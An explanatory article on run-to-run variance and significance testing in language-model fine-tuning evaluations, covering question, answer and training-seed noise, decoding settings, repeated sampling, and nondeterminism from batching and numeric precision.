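# Run-to-run variance and statistical significance in fine-tuning evaluations

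## What a score difference after fine-tuning can mean

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, adopt a style or improve at a skill such as mathematics. To judge the result, they usually run the model before and after training on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and compare the two percentages. A rise of two or three points is hard to interpret, because scores can also change when the model hasn't improved. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted long-established statistical methods for telling a gain from chance to language models, arguing that evaluations are experiments and that most of the field had not been analysing them that way.

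### From training to a percentage

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on fine-tuning (also known as post-training), describes three families of methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning trains it to give answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives it problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforces whatever led to correct ones. A recipe is the combination of data, algorithm and settings. Each execution of the recipe is a training run, and the weights it saves are a checkpoint.

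A number called the training seed fixes the random choices in a training run. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the seed determined the order of the training examples and the starting values of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that is trained while the original weights stay frozen. The same recipe with a different seed produces a different checkpoint.

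One widely used prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tells the model to reason briefly and then finish with a set phrase containing the letter of its answer. A program finds the letter and compares it with the key. A match counts as 1, anything else counts as 0, and the score is the average. In the main alternative, the model doesn't write an answer, and the program checks whether the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than the others. Lambert notes that this method is more common for models that have not yet been fine-tuned.

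The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Temperature controls how random that pick is. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that at temperature 1 the software samples from the model's learned probabilities unchanged. As the temperature falls towards zero, the most likely token takes nearly all of the probability. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, a sampling seed determines the draws, and a new seed may produce a different chain of reasoning and a different final answer letter. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, tend to score best above temperature zero, so most current evaluations of them involve this randomness.

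### Three claims behind one number

Suppose a base model scores 60% on a 500-question benchmark and its fine-tuned version scores 63%, with each model answering each question once. The base model answered 300 questions correctly and the fine-tuned model 315, a net change of 15 questions.

A paper that prints these two numbers could be making any of three claims, and authors often don't specify which.

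| Claim | What it asserts | Noise it must count |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark claim | This checkpoint is better than the base model on these 500 questions | Answer noise |
| Ability claim | This checkpoint is better on questions of this kind | Answer noise and question noise |
| Recipe claim | The recipe gives better models on average | Answer noise, question noise and training-run noise |

Answer noise is the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It is the only noise that matters for the benchmark claim, since the questions and the checkpoint are both fixed. Greedy decoding removes most of it, though hardware can still introduce small differences (*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference blog post, lists this among the sources of variability). Comparing the two scores, 315 and 300, is then enough to support the claim. But few people care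 about 500 particular questions. Wang (2025) gives two exceptions in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a driving-theory test whose questions are public and a list of important unsolved problems.

For the ability claim, the 500 questions are a sample from a much larger pool that the benchmark's makers could have used. Question noise is the variation in scores that comes from which questions were drawn. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But a score of 50 would typically change by about five questions in either direction on a new set of 100, so a two-question lead is very weak evidence of greater ability.

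*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

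Re-running an evaluation with several sampling seeds is a common check, but it cannot reveal question noise because every run uses the same questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured across three runs of one model with greedy decoding. It warns readers not to use those figures to judge whether two models differ.

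A claim that one recipe is better than another is also subject to training-run noise, the variation between checkpoints that one recipe produces under different training seeds. For weeks, Kirouane and Petrocheilos reasoned that if one recipe scored x and another scored y, the lower-scoring recipe was worse. This assumes that a second run of the first recipe would score x again. When they finally trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every data or recipe effect they had been interpreting.

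Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, make the same point in statistical terms, describing a checkpoint as a single sample from a recipe. In a random sample of 198 model cards for fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, they found 3 that reported results from more than one training run. This matters little to readers who download the published checkpoint, because they mainly need the ability claim, but readers who want to apply the recipe to their own data need the recipe claim, and a single run is very weak evidence for it. Choi and colleagues also want developers to report how often a run falls below a required score, because an average can hide the fact that a recipe occasionally fails badly.

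Luck in training can also make the benchmark claim true of a checkpoint while the ability claim is false. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) documents this for small image classifiers, which averaged 94.42% accuracy. Some seeds produced networks above 95%, which looks like a worthwhile improvement. But when the researchers divided the test images into two parts, the runs that did well on one part did hardly better than average on the other, provided training had gone on long enough, so their advantage was largely specific to the images in that part. Language models may behave differently, and the Greek run that fell to 68.7 looks more like a real failure than bad luck with the particular questions.

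### How the noises add up

The three kinds of noise combine by adding their variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). For a fixed model, the total variance is the question variance plus the average answer variance. A claim about a recipe adds the variance between training runs. For one run, scored on *N* independent questions with one answer to each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{V_{\text{question}} + V_{\text{answer}}}{N} + V_{\text{run}}$$

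Here $V_{\text{question}}$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, $V_{\text{answer}}$ measures how unpredictable its answer to a given question is, and $V_{\text{run}}$ measures how far one checkpoint's true accuracy is from the recipe's average. $V_{\text{run}}$ drops out for an ability claim, and both $V_{\text{run}}$ and $V_{\text{question}}$ drop out for a benchmark claim. Miller and Wang both use the part inside the fraction, which follows from the law of total variance.

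Two hypothetical base models illustrate the difference between answer variance and question variance. The first always answers 300 of the 500 questions correctly and always misses the other 200, so its answer variance is zero and its question variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, so all of its 0.24 is answer variance. The two scores are equally uncertain for an ability claim, but for a benchmark claim the first is exact while the second is as uncertain as before. One pass through the benchmark cannot distinguish the models, since both get about 60% of the questions right. Distinguishing them requires repeated answers to the same questions.

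Real models fall in between. Wang finds that a model's chances of success across questions roughly follow a U-shaped curve, with many questions it nearly always gets right, many it nearly always misses, and fewer in the middle. Under the curve Wang fits, the 0.24 splits into 0.12 of question variance and 0.12 of answer variance. The split changes with temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang measured more answer variance than question variance at temperature 0.8 and the reverse at 0.2, with about the same total.

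Because $V_{\text{run}}$ is outside the fraction, adding questions doesn't reduce it. Sampling randomness affects each question separately, so most of it cancels over hundreds of questions. Wang points out that a training seed affects all the questions together. If a run is two points worse across the board, a benchmark ten times as long will measure that difference more precisely but won't remove it, and only more training runs can average it out.

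### What the example can support

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation that the score would show if someone repeated the whole measurement many times. For the base model's 60% it is the square root of 0.24/500, or 2.2 percentage points. For the difference between the two scores it is 3.1 points, if one treats them as independent. (They are not quite independent, because both models faced the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison usually gives a smaller figure.)

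A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. It is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives −3 to +9 points. So the data are compatible with fine-tuning having lowered the model's ability by three points or raised it by nine.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. Three points is about one standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.33, so two equally able models would end up at least this far apart in about a third of such comparisons. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. When two models are equally able, this rule limits false positives, where the test finds a difference anyway, to one comparison in twenty.

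Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. If fine-tuning had truly added three points, this comparison would reach significance about one time in six, so the p-value of 0.33 is not evidence that the training failed. The benchmark has too few questions to detect a gain of that size reliably. Miller calculates that detecting a true three-point gain 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, assuming no answer noise and two models that largely agree on which questions are hard. With Miller's illustrative value for answer noise and one sampled answer per question, the same formula gives roughly 3,900.

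These figures all concern the ability claim. For the benchmark claim, Wang's even split lowers the standard error of the difference to 2.2 points and the p-value to 0.17, which is still far from significant. The uncertainty is greater for the recipe claim. The three Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and a recipe that unstable would raise the standard error in the example from 3.1 to about 5.4. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and one of these three had collapsed, so 4.4 is better treated as an illustration than as a typical value.

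### Noise and bias

The errors discussed so far are noise, which falls on either side of the true value and shrinks as more measurements are averaged. Bias shifts every measurement in the same direction, so repetition doesn't reduce it. A biased score can have a narrow confidence interval that is centered on the wrong value.

Score differences after fine-tuning often come from answer format. Lambert warns that scores can plummet when a model's answers don't match the format the grading program accepts. Suppose the base model in the example solved 315 problems but put 15 of its answers in a form the program could not read, and fine-tuning taught it only the required closing phrase. The three-point gain would then recur on new questions and with new seeds. With enough data, it would pass any significance test, even though the model would be no better at the subject.

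Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the training data, can raise a model's score without improving its general ability. A model that has memorised test questions really is better on those questions, but its higher score doesn't show that it is better on others of the same kind. The Tülu 3 paper, which documents an open set of fine-tuned models, searched popular training sets for eight-word overlaps with test questions and found that NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, shared material with the MATH benchmark. The standard error doesn't account for contamination, because its formula assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of their kind, and questions that the model has already seen are not.

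Lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise can bias a score. Miller describes a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions. Sampled at temperature 1, the model averages 67%. Under greedy decoding it always gives its more likely answer, which is the correct one whenever that has a chance above one half, so the score rises to 75%. This removes the randomness in the answers, but the eight extra points come only from the decoding setting. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

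## Variation from sampled answers and decoding settings

The random draw of each token makes a model's score vary from run to run. Two decoding settings, temperature and top-p, control that draw.

### From token probabilities to a spread of scores

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula for temperature. If the model assigns token $x$ the probability $Q(x)$, then at temperature $t$ the software draws it with probability

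$$Q_t(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_i Q(x_i)^{1/t}}$$

Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales, which gives 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots and rescales, which gives 43%, 28%, 17% and 12%.

Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the first three tokens in the example stay and the fourth can't appear. If the second token had 31% and the third 4%, the first two would already reach 91%, and top-p would remove the third as well. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, points out that tiny differences near the cutoff decide whether a token is available.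 Software usually applies temperature first, which can change the tokens that top-p removes. At a temperature of 0.5, the top two tokens hold 97%, so top-p removes both of the others.

A reasoning model makes thousands of these draws in one answer, and every token it draws becomes part of the text from which it computes the next probabilities. One early difference can lead to another method and another final answer. At fixed settings, though, each question $i$ has a definite probability $p_i$ that a sampled answer is correct. Running the benchmark once amounts to tossing one weighted coin per question, so across sampling seeds the score has a standard deviation of

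$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Questions that the model always or never solves add nothing to this. Questions it solves half the time add the most.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured these probabilities directly, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model solved it with greedy decoding and the success rate fell as the temperature rose, or greedy decoding failed and the success rate rose to a peak at a positive temperature before falling. For many easy questions in the second group, the peak was just above zero, so a little randomness was enough to get the model off a wrong path. Since the best temperature differs between questions, any single temperature is a compromise, and changing it affects the average score as well as the spread.

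### Twenty seeds on three mathematics benchmarks

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine fine-tuned reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, 20 times each with different sampling seeds. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). They kept temperature at 0.8 and top-p at 0.9, and report a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points.

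That can't be right if "standard deviation" has its usual meaning. When a model samples its answers independently, the standard deviation on 30 questions is at most 9.1 points, reached when the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. On 500 questions the maximum is 2.2 points. The chart's caption describes the same results as variation of up to 15% on AIME'24 and up to 13% on AMC'23. In a later table, based on ten seeds and settings tuned for each model, the nine models have standard deviations between 3.2 and 7.7 points on AIME'24, and no standard deviation in the table exceeds 8.9.

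The larger figures make more sense as ranges than as standard deviations. Twenty draws from a normal distribution typically span about 3.7 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 4 points would put roughly 15 points between the best and worst runs. A standard deviation of about 5 points is the better figure for AIME'24. That is still large: with a standard deviation of 4.8, two single runs of the same checkpoint would differ by at least two questions, or 6.7 points, nearly half the time.

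Scores on larger benchmarks vary much less between sampling seeds. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results for three sampling seeds per benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The standard deviation reached 4.2 points on the noisiest benchmark but averaged 0.2 or less on several large ones.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the decoding settings, averaging over seeds to mostly isolate the effect of each setting. Moving temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, changed a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Moving top-p over the same range, with temperature at 0.8, changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but a wider spread between seeds. Higher top-p generally raised accuracy without widening the spread.

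These shifts are bias, so averaging over more seeds won't remove them. They matter because published evaluations use different settings. Among the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list, developers reported AIME'24 scores at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and averaged over between 1 and 64 answers per question. A paper that copies its baseline score from another paper can therefore show a gain of several points that comes from the settings alone.

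### What repeated answers buy

Suppose the model answers each question K times, and the score for a question is the average of its K marks. Averaging K independent answers divides the answer variance by K. It does nothing to the differences in difficulty between questions, so for a fixed checkpoint

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{question}} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{K}\right)$$

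Miller calculates this for a benchmark whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution. The answer variance is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the same range, which is 1/6. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4. With K answers, it is multiplied by $(1+2/K)/3$. Two answers therefore remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

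Rerunning the model reduces the error less in a real case. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the small reasoning model from which several other models in the study were trained, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. With one answer per question, the total variance of the average score over 30 right-or-wrong questions is 0.287 × 0.713 / 30, which gives a standard error of 8.26 points. Subtracting the seed variance leaves 8.26² − 4.8² = 45.2, so about 6.7 points of question noise (the square root) would remain however many times someone reran the model.

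| Answers per question (K) | Variance in Miller's example, relative to K = 1 | AIME'24 standard error, these 30 questions only | AIME'24 standard error, questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 34% | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| No limit | 33% | 0 | 6.7 |

In the published figure, 28.7 ± 4.8, the first number is the average of ten runs and the second is the standard deviation of single-run scores, not the standard error of the average. That standard error is 1.5 points for a claim about these 30 problems, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 32%. For a claim about ability on problems of this kind, it is 6.9 points, and the interval is about 15% to 42%.

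Hochlehnert and colleagues found that averages over one or two runs on AIME'24 were very unstable, and they recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size. This is sensible advice for the benchmark claim, where ten runs cut the error by two thirds, but they cut the error for the ability claim by only a sixth.

The standard error should come from the question averages, each taken over the K marks on that question. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as separate observations, because several answers to one question aren't independent evidence about other questions. With 64 answers to each of 30 questions, applying the usual formula to all 1,920 marks would give a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 6.7.

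When more questions are available, they are usually a better purchase than more answers. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested this on systems that search for documents and then answer questions from them. They spent about 34 million tokens in each of three ways:

- 446 questions, with two searches per question and one answer per search, gave a standard error of 1.03 points.
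- 298 questions, with three searches and one answer per search, gave 1.18.
- 174 questions, with two searches and five answers per search, gave 1.54.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar result on MMLU. A plan that used two thirds of its calls for repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that used them for new questions and then for new prompt wordings. How much repeats can help depends on the benchmark. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) attributes the small maximum benefit it found partly to the mix of problem difficulties. The model solved many of the LeetCode programming problems nearly always or nearly never, and repeats can only remove noise from the problems in between. The low temperature of 0.3 also left less randomness to remove.

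AIME'24 has a fixed set of questions, so the remaining way to reduce noise is to sample more answers per question. This helps more when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels.

If the model answers in a single token, as on many multiple-choice tests, a developer can skip sampling and use the probability of the correct token as the score. Miller notes that this eliminates answer variance, which in the evenly spread example gives the same benefit as unlimited repeats. This method doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning before it.

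*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or searching over its answers) and 12 models 30 times each on six tasks. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%. If run scores are roughly normal, a 77% win rate means the true gap between the two strategies is about one standard deviation of a single run's score. Averaging four runs of each strategy would raise the win rate to about 93%, and averaging ten would raise it to 99%.

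The median 95% interval in the same study was about 5 points wide after three runs and less than 2 after thirty. But these intervals reflect only the variation from rerunning the same questions, and the HotpotQA test used just 100 questions. For a score near 50%, if half the variance came from the choice of questions and half from the sampled answers, the choice of questions alone would make the interval about 14 points wide. Thirty runs can therefore establish which strategy is better on those 100 questions, but they leave considerable doubt about which would be better on another 100.

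### Estimating answer noise question by question

The 4.8-point standard deviation in the AIME'24 example is uncertain because it was computed from ten runs. Its 95% interval is roughly 3.3 to 8.8 points, and the upper end exceeds the total error of 8.3. Ten runs therefore provide very little information about how much of the noise comes from the questions and how much from the sampled answers.

Wang shows that the same answers can give a far better estimate of the score's variance. With K answers to each of N questions, the usual method computes K benchmark scores and takes their variance. The better method computes the variance of the K marks on each question, averages it over the questions and divides by N. Both estimate the same quantity, but the usual method ignores the fact that randomness in the model's answers to one question is independent of randomness in its answers to another.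 With 100 questions and five answers to each, the better method has 400 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the variance), compared with four for the usual method.

In Wang's simulation of this case, with every answer a fair coin toss, the run-score estimate had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate. The run-score estimate was typically off by 71%, and the question-level estimate by 3%. Using fair coin tosses somewhat favors the question-level method. With difficulties spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives a variance ratio of about 140, which is still large enough to justify saving the mark for every answer and not only the totals.

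Question noise needs a correction. The average of five marks is still a noisy measure of a question's true success probability, so the variance of these averages across questions overstates the real differences in difficulty. The remedy is to subtract the estimated answer variance divided by K:

$$\hat V_{\text{question}} = \mathrm{Var}(\text{question averages}) - \frac{\hat V_{\text{answer}}}{K}$$

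Adding questions doesn't fix the overstatement, because the bias is the same for every question. In a comparison of two models on MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate of question variance was still off by 70% with 2,000 resampled questions. The correction matters for separating question noise from answer noise, but the standard error of the score should use the uncorrected variance, because the remaining answer noise is part of the score's error.

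The two estimates should agree if sampling is the only thing that changes between runs. If run scores vary much more than sampling would produce, something affected many answers at once. The results of Hochlehnert and colleagues contain two likely cases. On MATH500, over three seeds, a base model scored 51.7 ± 5.5 and a small RL-trained model scored 12.0 ± 6.5. Independent sampling would give standard deviations of at most 2.2 and 1.5 points at those scores. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

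Some evaluations keep only the run totals. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, is one of these, so it pools the variance from 18 combinations of model and condition, each run three times. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 points, so two single runs had to differ by 1.93 points to count as distinguishable on that benchmark.

Pooling assumes that the combinations are about equally noisy. The individual estimates ranged from 0.19 to 2.47, a factor of thirteen. However, estimates from three runs are so imprecise that 18 equally noisy combinations would typically show a factor of about eight, so the range alone does not rule out equal noise. One model, Kimi-k3, was the noisiest in every condition, which is better evidence of a real difference. The pooled threshold is probably too lenient for that model.

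### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it usually isn't a good substitute for repeated sampling. If every answer scores 0 or 1 and the average score is $\mu$, the total variance per question is $\mu(1-\mu)$, however it divides between questions and answers. So if lowering the temperature leaves the average unchanged, any decrease in answer variance is matched by an equal increase in question variance.

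Miller gives a true-or-false test on which the model's chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers correctly when its chance is above one half and always incorrectly when it is below. The average stays at 50%, but the question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the standard error is the same as before, but repeated answers could remove two thirds of the variance at temperature 1 and can't remove any under greedy decoding. If the chances are instead spread evenly from one third to 1, greedy decoding inflates the score from 67% to 75% and raises the question variance about fivefold.

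This account fits Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, where answer noise gave way to question noise and the total changed little. Ning and colleagues tested the idea directly by giving a model the same documents at temperatures 0.7 and 0. Disagreement between repeated answers fell from 14.3% at 0.7 to 3.4% at 0, but the standard error of the comparison they cared about barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.38 points.

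For long answers, greedy decoding doesn't reliably find the answer the model gives most often. It picks the most likely token at each step, which can lead to an answer the model rarely gives when sampling. That is why Orly and colleagues found easy questions that models fail at temperature zero but answer correctly just above it. Changing the temperature can therefore raise or lower the average score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers models working on multi-step software tasks, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed.

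Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make scores repeatable either. In the same study, it never reduced the variation between runs and sometimes increased it, in one case from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Potatmitis and colleagues tested three strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The interquartile range of the run scores was about as wide at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases wider.

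They conclude that token sampling doesn't explain the instability, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. GPT-4.1 Nano runs on OpenAI's servers, where temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output, and some of the strategies contain random steps of their own. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the variation at temperature 0.7 came from sampling, only that lowering the temperature is a poor remedy on such systems.

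Greedy decoding makes sense when users will run the model that way, because the evaluation then measures the behaviour they will get. It is also reasonable for comparing two models on one fixed set of questions on a tight budget, provided both models run greedily and the claim is limited to that setting.

### When fine-tuning sharpens the model

Fine-tuning can change how concentrated a model's probabilities are, which complicates comparisons at a fixed temperature. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the tuned model's number choices had lower entropy in every pair.

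Suppose a fine-tune only doubles the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. On two-option questions, a 60% chance of picking the right answer rises to 69%, and a 40% chance falls to 31%. If the model leans towards the right answer on most questions, its average score rises, and the rise will recur with new seeds and new questions. But the model's most likely answer to each question is unchanged, and halving the base model's temperature would have produced the same gain.

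*Entropy Regularization* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its method, which trains models towards lower entropy, and therefore reports greedy scores alongside scores sampled at temperature 0.8. Rescaling the logits never changes which token is most likely, so a gain that comes only from sharpening disappears under greedy decoding. This check takes little compute and is worth making, although greedy scores have the drawbacks already described.

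Another approach is to match the models' entropies. In *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a new fine-tuning method produced a model with an average entropy of 0.80, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 for two baselines. As a control, the paper multiplies the baselines' logits by 1.08 and 1.10 to match the new model's entropy, then samples as usual. This is equivalent to lowering the baselines' temperature by 7% to 9%.

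Reinforcement learning can require a much bigger temperature adjustment. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a base model with an RL-trained version on AMC'23. At temperature 0.6, the trained model's entropy was 0.22. Raising its temperature to 0.9 increased its entropy to 0.47, roughly matching the base model's entropy at temperature 0.6.

The best temperature can therefore differ before and after training, and whether it rises or falls depends on the training method. The same study found that the base model got worse above temperature 1, while the RL-trained model stayed fairly stable. According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), RL-trained models often improve as the temperature rises, whereas models trained to minimise entropy get steadily worse. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) runs the RL-trained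 Polaris-4B at 1.4, as its developers suggest. A base model tested only at that temperature could easily look worse than it is.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. This is a fairer way to test whether training improved a model than using one shared temperature, which may suit one model better. But the tuning has to be equally thorough for both models, and preferably done on questions outside the evaluation. If 11 temperatures were equally good and each score had 1.5 points of noise from sampling answers, the best of the 11 scores would be about 2.4 points too high, and tuning only the new model would give it that advantage.

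The value of a gain from sharpening depends on how people will use the model. Wang compares a model that has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly with one that has a 90% chance. If users can sample many answers and take the most common one, both models approach 100%, and the second model's only advantage is that it needs less computation. Sharpening can also do harm. A model with a 10% chance of solving each question has a much lower average score than one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. But with a reliable checker and enough attempts, as in formal proof, the first model eventually solves every question, while the second stays at 50%.

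## Variation that remains with greedy decoding: batching, hardware, software, prompts and judges

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, but a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The main cause is rounding in the arithmetic, which depends on what else the server is processing. Scores also depend on the hardware, the evaluation software, the wording of the prompt and, on tests without an answer key, the model that grades the answers.

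### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two to three decimal digits of precision. FP16 is somewhat more precise, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven digits.

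Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time, and so does a full pass through a language model if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He therefore rejects a common explanation for variation under greedy decoding, that a GPU spreads a sum over many cores and the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first.

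Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software divides up each sum. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits one sum between several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' requests can change the answer to a prompt.

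Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Rounding can change a greedy choice only when the top two tokens are almost tied. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared TinyLlama-1.1B in BF16 and FP16 on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The two formats produced different text on 59 of them. Where the outputs split, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

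Such ties are rare at any one token, but a long answer has thousands of tokens where one could occur, and one changed token can alter everything after it, as with sampling. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests one at a time and then on a busy server. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once they differed, they rarely matched again.

### From changed text to changed scores

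Most changes in the text don't affect the grade. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran all 1,319 GSM8K test problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B with greedy decoding at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

The effect is larger on harder problems. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. In a before-and-after study, these changes would look like six problems learned and nine forgotten through training.

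To find out how much of this variation came from batching, Xu and colleagues ran the two-pass comparison with 64 requests in progress at once and again with one at a time. The grade changed on 16 problems with 64 requests and on 4 with one (p = 0.005). The extracted answer, which can change from one wrong value to another without affecting the grade, differed on 25 and 5 problems respectively. Batching was therefore the main cause. They used a hosted service, so the remaining changes may come from other customers' requests or from something deeper in the system.

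If each of 16 flips is equally likely to help or hurt, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √16/200, or 2 points. With 4 flips it is 1 point, so sending requests one at a time removes three quarters of the flips but only half of the noise. An apparent two-point gain on 200 questions could easily come from batching.

Counting which problems a model gained or lost is even less reliable. Xu and colleagues chose 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, and 18.9% of them changed between solved and unsolved when judged by a single greedy answer. Only 0.8% changed when the success rate over 128 sampled answers had to clearly cross 50%.

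Long reasoning makes greedy scores much noisier. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, evaluated four models greedily on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of AIME'24 scores was 9.2 points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 4.6 for the other reasoning model, and less than 2 for the two models that don't write long reasoning. On the 500 questions of MATH500, it was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. The variation nearly vanished in FP32.

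For comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between sampled runs of the same 7B model on AIME'24. So for a model that reasons at length, a greedy score in BF16 can be about as noisy as a sampled one. A single greedy run doesn't show this noise, which makes it the worse choice.

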